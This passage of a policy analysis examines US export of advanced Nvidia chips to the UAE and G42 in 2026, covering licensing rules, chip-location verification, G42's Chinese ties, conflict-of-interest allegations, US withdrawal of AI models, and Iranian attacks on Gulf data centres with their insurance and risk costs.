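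Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, announced the first delivery of Nvidia chips on 8 May 2026, almost a year after the agreement, but did not say how many it included. "The UAE is all in on American tech, we are not hedging," he said, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026).

| Date | Event | Quantity or scope |
|---|---|---|
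| November 2023 | Licence requirement begins | Every sale of advanced chips |
| January 2025 | Biden rule, withdrawn in May | About 50,000 H100s through 2027 |
| May 2025 | Preliminary agreement | 500,000 chips a year, a fifth for G42 |
| October 2025 | First licences under the agreement | American companies only |
| November 2025 | Licence for G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s |
| May 2026 | First delivery announced | Not published |
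| July 2026 | Licence-free purchases begin | Listed buyers, with no number in the rule |
| April 2027 | G42's approval due to expire | – |

### Who can buy without a licence

Since 10 July 2026, UAE government agencies and certain companies have been able to buy advanced chips without seeking US permission each time. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the rule published in the Federal Register, lists G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other companies in the UAE still need a licence, or can apply to join the list. Neither Anthropic nor Together AI, a possible tenant of the campus, is on it.

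BIS also moved the UAE into a group of favoured countries that includes most NATO members but not Israel or Saudi Arabia. The UAE is the only country in the group that belongs to none of the international bodies through which supplier countries coordinate export controls, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's help against Iran and its investment in the United States, "valued at over $1 trillion". That figure looks much more like the UAE's pledge than money already spent.

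BIS expects the change to eliminate about 50 licence applications a year and save $950 in paperwork. The greater benefit is that a company can order chips for a building without wondering whether officials will approve them before the building opens.

The approval for government agencies excludes state-owned corporations such as ADNOC, so the company would need a licence to install a rack of GB300s in its own headquarters. It can still run its agents on chips that OpenAI or G42 holds, because BIS has generally treated renting computing power as a service, not an export of chips. The rule also eases access to some American equipment for oil and gas production, but ADNOC would need separate approval for that.

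G42's permission expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, G42 and Core42 must either apply again or "become U.S. companies", a phrase the rule does not define. G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Another option is to set up a new company in the United States. G42 would not comment on the talks. A sale would be a large concession. Fortune (2023) described Sheikh Tahnoon as G42's controlling shareholder, and Abu Dhabi has spent eight years building the company into its national AI champion.

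American ownership would make it politically harder for BIS to reverse its July rule, but BIS could still do so. It issued the rule without asking for public comment and could change it the same way, even for American companies on the list. TNW, by contrast, argues that American ownership is the only arrangement that would not need renewing.

Losing the approval would not necessarily stop Stargate UAE, because the permissions for OpenAI and Oracle have no expiry date, but the effect would depend on who owns the chips. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) advises companies that a seller has to check the purchaser, the final recipient and every end user. If G42 owns the chips, as Epoch AI thinks likely, Oracle or OpenAI might have to buy the later ones instead. That would not help G42's own cloud business, which is supposed to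 sell computing to foreign banks and ministries.

### Checking where the chips are and who uses them

China could benefit from chips in Abu Dhabi if someone shipped them to China or if a Chinese company rented time on them over the internet. Shipping is harder for a system like the GB300, since a full rack weighs more than a tonne and needs liquid cooling. With renting, an inspection would find no racks missing, and a customer in Shenzhen could sign up through a shell company in a third country.

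G42 plans to keep its American chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, with restricted access, screened staff, constant monitoring and separation from its other systems. The US and UAE governments guided its design. In February 2026, G42 announced a "common operating picture" that would let American officials see where the chips are, who controls them and how they are being used.

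The announcement does not specify how G42 would verify a chip's location, but a common proposal is to time the chip's replies to a trusted server. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than about 200 kilometres away. A few such servers around Abu Dhabi could show that a chip had not been moved to China.

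Tracking use is more difficult. G42 wants to record computing work cryptographically, down to the token, which should make the records hard to falsify. The records wouldn't show who is behind an account, so G42 still has to check its customers' ownership and bank details, much as a bank does.

The measures were largely plans in February. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* now describes the common operating picture as a pilot. It quotes Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, who told Congress that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency". Checking that claim will require tests by people who do not work for G42, such as investigators who try to rent computing under a false identity.

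### G42's Chinese suppliers and investments

American officials distrusted G42 because of its connections to China. Huawei had supplied it with servers and other data centre equipment, and in late 2023 The New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies were worried about such ties. Peng Xiao replied that G42 had always handled data carefully and would phase out Huawei hardware, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft invested in G42 in April 2024 under a binding assurance agreement that the US and UAE governments helped to shape. It covers cybersecurity, export controls and data protection.

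G42 also transferred its investments in Chinese companies to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* treats this as an attempt to hide the ties. The transfer matters less for the security of the chips than the removal of Huawei's equipment, since owning shares in a Chinese company does not give anyone access to a server. But the transfer weakens the claim that the people who control G42 have broken with China.

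The Democrats' report also cites a Financial Times article about Biden-era intelligence that G42 had provided American technology that China used to improve its missiles. If true, this would be far more serious than owning Chinese shares, but the intelligence is secret, so outsiders can't judge it. Helberg told Congress in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough checks, G42 had cut its Chinese ties.

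UAE officials talk of "decoupling" from China in AI while trying to keep broader economic ties with both the United States and China, and China is pressing to keep its influence, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*. The UAE has never promised to break with China altogether, and the telecoms operator e&, which sells computing together with Core42, has continued to work with Huawei. Such ties are normal for a trading country, but they mean American officials have to trust that AI is kept separate from Chinese business across the UAE's economy as well as within G42.

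Licences for G42 were contentious when officials had to approve them. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the July rule leaves no room for that debate within the administration.

### Surveillance inside the UAE

The security conditions are meant to stop China from using the chips, but they do much less to limit how the UAE's own police and security services might use them. Helberg said the tracking would show that nobody was using G42's computers in ways that violate American or Emirati law, but that standard would not rule out surveillance that Emirati law allows.

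Abu Dhabi already runs a large camera network called Falcon Eye, and Dubai runs one called Oyoon. The Senate Democrats quote The New York Times as reporting that American intelligence agencies identified a social media app Peng Xiao once ran as a tool for tracking users' movements and conversations. The app's makers denied spying. Limits on the newest chips would not have prevented the camera networks or the app's alleged tracking, because recognising faces and collecting messages take little computing.

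A security service that records millions of conversations can normally afford enough staff to listen to very few of them, but a language model could summarise them all and flag the ones that criticise the government. The campus's first phase alone would have more than enough computing power for this.

OpenAI and Microsoft restrict such work in their usage rules and could refuse it on their systems. But G42 has its own chips and can run models whose developers have no say over their use. The July rule also gives UAE government agencies easier access to items that the United States controls for "crime control" reasons, including some police equipment. The conditions published so far for chip exports concern the security of American technology, but Congress could also require protection of residents.

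### The Trump family's crypto company

Four days before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company, for $500 million. The Senate Democrats' report, relying on The Wall Street Journal, says Trump family entities received at least $187 million up front. At least $31 million went to the family of Steve Witkoff, a World Liberty co-founder whom Trump had chosen as his Middle East envoy. Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel then joined World Liberty's board.

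A few months later, MGX paid for its Binance stake with World Liberty's stablecoin, and the administration agreed in principle to the 500,000 chips a year that same month. Under the July 2026 rule, BIS will also "favorably review" applications involving MGX. This provision is one sentence in the 17-page document, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it.

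The White House has said that Trump's assets are in a trust run by his children and that he has no conflict of interest. Helberg answered the accusation by telling Congress that the UAE could have got the technology anyway, because the administration wants to export AI chips.

Some evidence supports Helberg's answer. On the day G42 received its licence for 35,000 chips, Saudi Arabia's Humain received one for the same number, without any reported purchase of World Liberty. The comparison is imperfect because the Trump family also has business partners in Saudi Arabia. In July, the UAE also obtained licence-free access that Saudi Arabia did not, though the UAE's help in the war could also explain that.

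The Democrats weaken their case by including G42's own announcement of its security plans in their list of ten policy actions that benefited the UAE. No investigation has found that anyone traded chips for money, and the public evidence consists of payments and favourable decisions that came close together. The conflict of interest exists even if no such trade took place, since a foreign official paid the president's family while the official's companies needed the president's permission. This also creates a risk for the UAE, because a later administration that wanted to cancel the permission could cite the conflict as a reason.

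### The argument that Gulf computing helps the United States

Supporters of the exports think a data centre full of Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi extends American influence. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, appeared with Peng Xiao in Davos in January 2026, and the press release *U.S. AI Advisor Sacks Highlights UAE and G42 as Critical Partners* (PR Newswire, 2026) presented the partnership as important to American competitiveness. Soliman, of the Middle East Institute, argues that Gulf computing aligned with American companies could outdo China's efforts to spread its AI across the Middle East, Africa and South Asia. For example, a Kenyan ministry that builds its services on OpenAI's models in Abu Dhabi would find it costly to switch to Chinese ones.

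If Washington refused permission, the UAE would probably build a smaller campus in the short run rather than one with Chinese chips, because China could not supply hundreds of thousands of comparable chips a year today. That lets Washington insist on strict conditions. In ten years China may have more to offer, and a country that Washington had turned away would be a natural customer.

The exports also give the United States leverage, because the UAE would need newer chips from it every few years. The UAE gains some leverage too. The more computing OpenAI and Microsoft have in Abu Dhabi, the more they would lose if relations worsened, and the harder they would lobby against any new restriction.

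### A new rule on remote use and a new Congress

The United States has begun to restrict Chinese companies' remote rental of advanced chips. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that companies headquartered in China or Macau need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate, Crowell & Moring report. Chinese companies could still rent time in other companies' data centres. Since 19 November, a new rule has required licences for chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

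The Abu Dhabi campus loses few customers directly, since it was never open to Chinese tenants, but some of its American tenants' customers are Chinese. Companies on the July list probably have to comply as well, because under the Federal Register text their approval does not override restrictions on particular uses and users. G42 will have to know who its customers' customers are, which its monitoring system is least able to show.

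In early December Congress was also weighing stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill. Lawmakers have previously proposed requiring chipmakers to serve American buyers first and to build location checks into their chips. The checks would suit G42, which has already promised something similar. But if American buyers came first, orders from Abu Dhabi would have to wait whenever Nvidia could not meet demand, even if they were licensed.

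Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Warren is in line to chair the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, and could then subpoena the records on MGX and World Liberty that she has been asking for. Democrats could not easily repeal the July rule, because overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both houses. But they can make the administration's next decision more embarrassing, because G42's approval expires three months after they take over. The administration will then have to decide what counts as a "U.S. company" while committees are asking about payments from G42's chairman to the president's family.

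### When Washington withdraws a model

The Commerce Department has restricted AI models as well as chips. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered access by foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that such a letter takes effect immediately and applies only to the company that receives it, and that the government did not publish this one.

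Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it could not check users' nationality in real time, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, DW reported.

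The June order cut off users in the UAE, although it was not aimed at the country. Four weeks later, BIS recognised the UAE as one of America's most trusted partners. An ally can therefore lose access because officials are worried about a model, even if they have no complaint about the ally.

If ADNOC's agents were running on an OpenAI model and the government issued the same order, the wells would keep pumping, because the systems that control valves and pressure do not depend on a language model. Field planning would stop, but a 19-day break is tolerable in work that used to take months. Losing the agents that follow prices, refining and cargoes would matter sooner, because people make decisions about these every day. At 3 million barrels a day and $70 a barrel, ADNOC would sell about $4 billion of oil in 19 days. If the agents normally added 1% to the oil's value, the interruption would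 cost around $40 million.

That is a small loss for ADNOC, as long as its staff can still do the work the old way. After five years of relying on agents, they might have forgotten how, or ADNOC might have replaced them. A permanent order would do much more harm than a short one, but the timing could matter more than the length. If OpenAI also had to suspend its cybersecurity work for ADNOC, ADNOC could lose part of its defences in the middle of a crisis.

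ADNOC could fall back on an older model. The June order covered only Anthropic's two most capable models, and the other Claude models stayed available. But agents that work well with one model can fail with another, which may interpret instructions or use a simulator differently. Engineers would need to test the replacement before an emergency. The companies have not published their contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has to keep such a model ready.

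### What local computers, data and models protect

Running the agents on computers in the UAE protects ADNOC if somebody cuts an undersea cable or a foreign data centre fails. It gives little protection against an order like the one in June, which covered transfers within a country as well as exports. OpenAI would have to obey such an order wherever the chips were.

Keeping the data in the UAE is more useful. If ADNOC holds its own well records in a clean, standard form, it can connect them to another company's model, and Inception42's work on the data would keep its value. But local storage does not fully protect the data from American authorities, because a 2018 law lets them compel a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is abroad. G42 may have to become an American company to keep buying chips, which could bring the computers holding ADNOC's reservoir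 data more firmly under American law.

If access were cut off, ADNOC and G42 could keep using only the models they can run without the developer's help. Developers of open-weight models publish the numerical values that make the model work, so anyone with enough chips can download a copy and keep it. The UAE has made several such models, including the Falcon family. In July 2026, four weeks after Anthropic's models came back, G42 joined an alliance for open AI started by Nvidia. *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (Combs, 2026) quotes Peng Xiao as saying, "Frontier open models are essential." In October, G42 signed memoranda of understanding with AMI Labs, AI researcher Yann LeCun's company, according to TradeArabia's *G42 and Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs sign MoUs*.

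Open models are usually somewhat less capable than the best closed ones, and many of the strongest come from China. If G42 kept a Chinese model isolated, running it on American chips would not send data to China, but it would be awkward for a company trying to persuade Washington that it has cut its Chinese ties. The new partnerships might in time give G42 a better choice.

ADNOC would not need the best model to keep working through a cut-off. Every few months, it could give an open model and OpenAI's model the same tasks and have engineers compare the results. If the open model's field plans were nearly as good, Washington would have only modest power over the project. If they were much worse, ADNOC would know which jobs it should keep people able to do, even after handing them over to agents.

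## War with Iran and the safety of Gulf data centres

A backup model would keep ADNOC's agents running if the US government cut off access to OpenAI, but not if a missile hit the computers they run on. Iran attacked American-owned data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in 2026, and some were still mostly out of service more than six months later.

### The war in the Gulf, February to December 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Arab states that host American forces, and blocked most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The UAE faced more of these attacks than any other country. It said it had intercepted 551 ballistic missiles, 29 cruise missiles and 2,265 drones by 10 May. By then, the attacks had killed 15 people.

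Some of the attacks got through. After a drone started a fire at the Ruwais industrial complex, ADNOC shut down its refinery there, which can process 922,000 barrels of oil a day. Emirates Global Aluminium said it might need a year to restore production at its damaged smelter in Abu Dhabi. The UAE also struck back, and in April it secretly bombed a refinery on Iran's Lavan Island.

A two-week ceasefire began on 8 April, and on 21 April the United States extended it indefinitely while continuing to blockade Iranian ports. On 17 June the two countries signed a memorandum to end the war, but Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait, and the United States resumed its air strikes on 8 July. The fighting slowed in August and picked up again in September.

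On 8 October President Trump promised not to resume strikes before the American elections on 3 November. But US forces carried out small strikes on Iran's Qeshm Island on 2 November, the day ADNOC signed with OpenAI. Later that month Iran attacked Bahrain and Kuwait with drones. Shipping through the strait was about 65% below its pre-war level in mid-November, and the two sides had not reached a settlement by early December.

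### Attacks on data centres

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, groups its data centres into regions, including one in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Each region has several availability zones, which are separate sites supposed to back one another up. 404 Media reported that on the afternoon of 1 March, "objects" hit a data centre in one of the UAE zones and started a fire, and about 60 AWS services went down in the region. AWS confirmed the next day that drones had directly struck two of its UAE sites and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026).

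The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to put out fires did further damage. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* reports that one site lost 14 racks of servers and that cooling systems failed. Fourteen racks are a small loss for a large data centre, so the damage to power, cooling and the building probably did more to keep the site closed.

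The National (2026) reported that the damage disrupted services used by businesses, financial institutions and government bodies. Careem, a Dubai ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its operations to other AWS regions overnight. Customers who relied on a second zone in the same country were worse off, because the attack disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Backup zones work well when failures are unrelated. If each zone had a one in a thousand chance of being down on a given day, two particular zones would both be down on one day in a million, but that calculation doesn't apply when someone is attacking both.

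The outage in Bahrain got worse over the following months. Kong, a software company that used the region, had lost several zones there and on 2 April had no date for restoring its service, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Al-Eqtisadiah reported that satellite images from that month showed damage at two Amazon sites. This supports the claim of a strike, but not necessarily of total destruction.

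In early September the Bahrain region was not operating, and customers could not recover data stored only there, according to the database company MongoDB's status page, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026). AWS also announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones and was still working on the other two, which were also affected, according to its notice reproduced on the outage tracker StatusGator. AWS said most customers had restarted elsewhere using backups or data they could still copy. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reported that AWS had given no date for finishing repairs. Businesses usually expect a cloud service to be down for no more than a few hours a year.

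| Date | Target | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Two AWS sites in the UAE | Direct drone hits, fire, loss of power | AWS's statements |
| Early March | AWS site in Bahrain | Damage from a drone that landed nearby | AWS's statements |
| 2 April | Oracle data centre in Dubai | The Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted it | Iranian claim |
| July | Two Amazon sites in Bahrain | Visible damage after a missile attack | Iranian claim and satellite images |
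| – | Stargate UAE | Iran threatened the site | No public report of a strike |

Oracle is one of the companies due to operate Stargate UAE, so the claimed attack in Dubai and the threat to the campus concern the same project. When the war began, the campus was a building site, and an attack would have delayed the work and destroyed some construction materials. The threat will become more serious once Khazna installs the chips for the first 200 MW, because an attack could then destroy equipment worth several billion dollars.

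Iran gave different reasons for different attacks. A news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards said the March strike in Bahrain was meant to establish how data centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. *An Amazon data center in Bahrain destroyed* (Williams, 2026) reports that the July attack was retaliation for American strikes on civilian infrastructure at Darkhovin, the site of an Iranian nuclear power plant. Abu Dhabi could answer the first complaint by keeping military work off the campus, but that would not protect it from retaliation, because Iran would be choosing the site for its American owners or users. The ties to Washington that got G42 its chips also make the campus a more attractive target.

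### Why a large campus is hard to protect

Anyone can buy satellite images of the campus, and Epoch AI has used one to count its buildings. Abu Dhabi city is about 230 kilometres from the Iranian coast. A slow attack drone covers that distance in a little over an hour and a ballistic missile in a few minutes.

The UAE's air defences stop most drones, but protecting a data centre requires stopping nearly all of them. In the first three days of the war, the UAE detected 689 drones and intercepted 645, or 94%. If Iran sent 50 drones at the campus and the defences had the same chance of stopping each one, about three would get through, and the chance of stopping all 50 would be 4%. At a 99% interception rate, that chance would be 60%. Extra defences around the site could achieve that rate, but they need a steady supply of interceptors. The United States had used about 65% of its Patriot interceptor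 missiles by July, so the UAE cannot count on quick replacements.

Thick concrete can protect servers but not everything they depend on. Chillers and fans have to release heat into the open air, and transformers and backup generators usually stand outside too. An Nvidia rack like those planned for the campus produces about 140 kilowatts of heat. If 50 litres of water were circulating around it and the chillers stopped, the water would warm by about two-thirds of a degree every second. The chips would have to shut down within about a minute unless the site had large tanks of cold water. A shutdown need not damage the chips, but manufacturers can take two years or more to deliver a large replacement transformer.

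The campus's size gives it some protection, because one drone is unlikely to disable more than one of Stargate UAE's ten planned buildings unless it hits a shared substation. Officials have also considered spreading the later phases over several sites. An attacker would then need more weapons to stop all the computing, but Abu Dhabi would have to defend more places and build more power connections.

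Undersea cables are less of a weakness for AI than for many other businesses. Several of the UAE's international cables land at Fujairah, outside the Strait of Hormuz, and connect to Abu Dhabi by fibre across the desert. Most traffic to Europe then passes through the Red Sea, where cable cuts slowed Microsoft's cloud service in September 2025. Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen have since stepped up their attacks nearby. Repairs can take months because a cable ship has to stay in one place for days, which few owners will allow under fire.

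Text uses very little of a cable's capacity, however. If the first phase's 100,000 processors each wrote 1,000 tokens a second, their combined output would be about 4 gigabits a second. One modern undersea cable can carry thousands of times as much. One or two surviving cables could therefore keep most of the campus's customers connected, though users might notice slower replies if traffic took a longer route, and those sending large amounts of video would have more trouble. Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar are more exposed because they lie deep inside the Gulf.

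The closure of the strait is a bigger problem for construction. Airlines can deliver chips, but transformers, chillers, generators and steel normally come by sea, and the main ports of Dubai and Abu Dhabi are inside the strait. Importers can land cargo at Fujairah and send it on by truck, although Iranian drones hit that port too. Before the war, Khazna ordered the first-phase equipment that takes a long time to deliver. For the other eight buildings of Stargate UAE, it will need hundreds of large shipments at wartime freight and insurance rates.

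### What the danger adds to the cost

Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, so an owner has to buy separate cover or carry the risk. The price depends on the expected loss:

yearly premium = chance of a strike × share of the site destroyed × value of the site + insurer's margin

Owners have not published what they pay for insurance in the Gulf, so these figures are illustrative. A one-gigawatt site worth $30 billion, with a 4% chance each year of a strike that destroys a fifth of it, has an expected loss of $240 million a year. An insurer adding a 25% margin would charge $300 million, or 1% of the site's value. That is more than the $263 million a year that the site might save on electricity, so those savings can offset only a small risk of war.

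Lenders face a similar risk, especially since insurers tend to set prices one year at a time, while a construction loan may last fifteen years. If the owners borrowed 70% of the cost and paid one percentage point more in interest, they would owe another $210 million a year. Customers may also want spare computers in another country. Reserving capacity elsewhere equal to a tenth of the site's would cost about $450 million a year in chips and buildings, assuming the same construction cost.

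| Added cost for one gigawatt | Assumption | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| War insurance | 1% of $30 billion | $300 million |
| Higher interest | One percentage point on $21 billion | $210 million |
| Spare capacity abroad | A tenth of the site | $450 million |
| Total | | $960 million |

After savings on electricity, the site would cost about $700 million a year more than one in a safe country, or $3.5 billion over the chips' five-year life. Chips worth $20 billion would lose that much value in about ten and a half months of sitting unused. On these assumptions, a company that expected to wait a year longer for power in America would do better in Abu Dhabi, though not if it could open a site in Texas on the same day. If the chance of a strike were 12% instead of 4%, the insurance alone would cost another $600 million a year, and Abu Dhabi would be the better choice only if the company expected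 to wait more than a year and a half longer for power in America.

Protecting staff adds less to the cost but can delay the work. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that the state-backed companies building the campus took steps to protect workers at the height of the war. Builders can provide shelters and pay people more to stay, but they can't keep a crane operating during a missile alert. Foreign specialists who install chips or repair cooling systems may also refuse to come, leaving expensive chips idle.

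The type of work affects how much spare capacity a customer needs. A company answering questions with an AI model can keep copies of the model in several countries and redirect users if one site fails. Training is harder to move because it requires many connected chips in one place, but the developer can save the model's progress regularly and resume elsewhere. A customer that has promised to keep its data in the UAE has fewer backup sites to choose from.

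ADNOC wants its agents to run on computers inside the country. A second copy of its reservoir records in another emirate would survive a fire but might not survive a coordinated attack. The company could cheaply store tapes in an underground vault, or keep an encrypted copy abroad and hold the key at home. Estonia similarly keeps copies of government records in Luxembourg, in a "data embassy" that it controls. Backups would protect the records, but ADNOC would still need somewhere to run the agents. If it ruled out foreign computers, it would have to pay for spare ones in the UAE or have its staff ready to work without the agents.

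Abu Dhabi could offer to cover tenants' war losses itself. This would shift the cost of war risk from OpenAI to the state without reducing it, and the state would have to pay claims when the same war was probably cutting its oil income.

### How companies responded

In the week before ADIPEC, ExxonMobil and Chevron cancelled their executives' trips to the Gulf, citing security, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi’s ADNOC, G42 sign deal with OpenAI* (2026). Trump had just said that the United States might carry out another military operation against Iran, but Sam Altman still attended ADIPEC.

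These decisions are weak evidence of whether the Gulf is a good place for a data centre. An oil executive can cancel a visit with almost no consequences, and ExxonMobil still has a long-term interest in Abu Dhabi because it owns part of the Upper Zakum oilfield. Altman needed Emirati money, so he had an unusually strong reason to travel. The risk of a short visit also differs from the risk to a building that has to survive for twenty years.

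Amazon asked customers using the affected regions to continue moving their work elsewhere, and said many were already operating successfully from other parts of the world. The advice was sensible, but following it also showed Gulf businesses that they could manage without a local data centre. Some will return for faster service or because regulators require local storage, but others may stay away.

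The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the Abu Dhabi campus by mid-September and that the deal appeared to have stalled. OpenAI had therefore been announced as the user of the first two buildings without being bound to pay rent. None of the four agreements it announced in Abu Dhabi in November was a lease. The war may explain the delay, but OpenAI has also had trouble raising money and has cut back foreign projects far from Iran. Until it signs, OpenAI can ask Abu Dhabi to take on more of the war risk.

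Construction of the campus continued through the war. This is strong evidence that Abu Dhabi still wants it, but weaker evidence that the campus makes commercial sense, because G42, Khazna and their state backers can accept a lower return for political reasons. They had also spent a good deal before the war began, so finishing two partly built buildings can be worthwhile even if starting them today would not be.

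Private foreign investors have less reason to accept a poor return, and advisers say they are split between going ahead and waiting. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that international partners in the Gulf projects will have to bear rising risks and costs as long as the war continues. Most of the outside money in MGX's fund is meant for the United States, not for buildings in Abu Dhabi, so it doesn't show whether foreign investors will back the Gulf projects.

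### Whether the Gulf can still sell itself as a safe place for computing

The attacks make it hard for the UAE to keep promoting itself as a safe place to store other countries' data. Before March, customers could assume that Iran would threaten the Gulf's oil facilities but not its cloud services. Customers now know that Iran will attack data centres, that backup sites can fail together and that repairs can take most of a year. A peace agreement would make another attack less likely, but customers would still remember these. A hospital or bank that can store its data elsewhere has little reason to keep its only copy of important records in the UAE.

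Companies routinely work in dangerous places, which supports the view that the risk can be priced. Oil companies have operated in the Gulf through several wars because the oil was worth it, but they had to work where the oil was. OpenAI can put its chips in another country, so Abu Dhabi has to offer something that makes up for the danger, such as power a year earlier than elsewhere. It also has to keep that advantage as American developers build their own power plants.

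The risk can probably be priced when OpenAI is answering users' questions, because it can send them to other sites during an attack. It will be much harder for the Gulf to win customers who rely on a single data centre. Xiao's plan to export intelligence depends on both groups, and the second includes foreign ministries and banks, which tend to have fewer backup sites than OpenAI.

A signed lease would be the best evidence of how much the danger lowers the campus's value to tenants. If OpenAI agreed to rent the full gigawatt for ten years and accepted most of the risk of war damage, that would show that a company with alternatives thought the campus was worth the danger. A lease that let OpenAI leave after an attack, or had Abu Dhabi guarantee its losses, would show only that OpenAI liked the site when someone else carried the risk. Rent well below that of similar American sites, after allowing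 for cheaper power, would suggest that tenants wanted a discount for the danger.

The terms insurers and lenders offer could provide similar evidence without any company having to explain its strategy. If several private insurers offered war cover for about 1% of a site's value a year and banks lent without a state guarantee, the risk would be expensive but manageable. If they refused, or if insurers charged 5%, few private companies would choose Abu Dhabi, however quickly EWEC could connect them to power. At 5%, a one-gigawatt site would pay $1.5 billion a year for insurance, a third of the yearly cost of its chips and buildings.

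If Amazon rebuilds its UAE zones and the customers who fled come back, the March attack will seem to have caused a very long outage rather than ended the region's cloud business. Amazon could instead reopen a smaller site, used mainly by organisations legally required to keep data in the country. Abu Dhabi would then still have local demand for computing, but much less reason to expect foreign customers to use five gigawatts of capacity.
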